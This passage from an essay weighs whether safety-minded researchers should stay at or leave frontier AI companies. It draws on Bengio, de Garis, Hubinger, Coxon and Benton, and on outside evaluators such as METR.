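Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend the time on the later stages of training anyway. A third replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is plausible, and independent evaluators inside the company would make it more so.

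Bengio is not satisfied with delays like this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also addressed the Security Council and said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio agreed, but thought the leaders of the big laboratories were not acting as if they believed they had one. De Garis also thought humanity would be choosing to build artilects, and he too continued his work on artificial brains.

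### Staying and leaving

Unlike outsiders, the people who stay see new models before the public does, have enough computing power to run large experiments, and can test a safeguard on the system that needs it. Even Bengio grants that this is a real reason to stay. De Garis had a much weaker reason, because his warnings drew on almost nothing he learned in his laboratory. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, people listen because he would know if it had one.

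If everyone who shares de Garis's fears resigned, people who worry less would do more of the work, as he predicted for weapons laboratories. Employees who stay can also act together. In July 2026, 1,386 people at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They pointed out that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

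But a person can go on giving these reasons for years without changing anything. Bengio quotes Coxon, who described to *Time* an atmosphere "of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If a reputation for safety attracts talented people to Anthropic, as Amodei's story about recruitment suggests, the safety team may also be helping the company to build more powerful models faster.

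Researchers who leave the big AI companies can go to organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He advises researchers at the big companies and also wants them to join organisations like his, so he has an interest in what they decide.

Bengio's plan may also take too long. The notes to Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with him, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, describe a design that starts with an AI that makes honest predictions and turns it into a capable agent. Critics quoted there doubt that the design would be as technically solid in practice. They also warn that the leading systems are advancing so fast, and at such expense, that it could arrive too late to matter. This is a serious problem if the forecasts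 for 2027 are even roughly right.

Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which evaluates the companies' systems and doesn't have to build a rival. That November, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of METR's estimate, so an outside evaluator can influence what people believe about the danger. But METR depends on companies to let it see what they are doing, which is one reason a law on access would matter.

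Resigning can also draw more attention to a warning than staying does. Coxon's seven posts had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, or 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. Coxon was a little-known researcher, so fame doesn't explain the difference. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observes that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but without public support from important staff who were still at the company, as Coxon had from staff at Anthropic. Coxon might have had a much smaller audience if Hubinger had resigned years earlier, or had stayed and kept quiet.

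The decision to stay or leave should also depend on the person's work. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his leaving took a little effort out of the race, unless somebody just as good replaced him. If Hubinger left, the most advanced models might get less safety research, so he has a better reason to stay, provided that the company acts on what his team finds. De Garis's job was much more like Coxon's, since he spent his time trying to make artificial brains work and none of it trying to make them safe.
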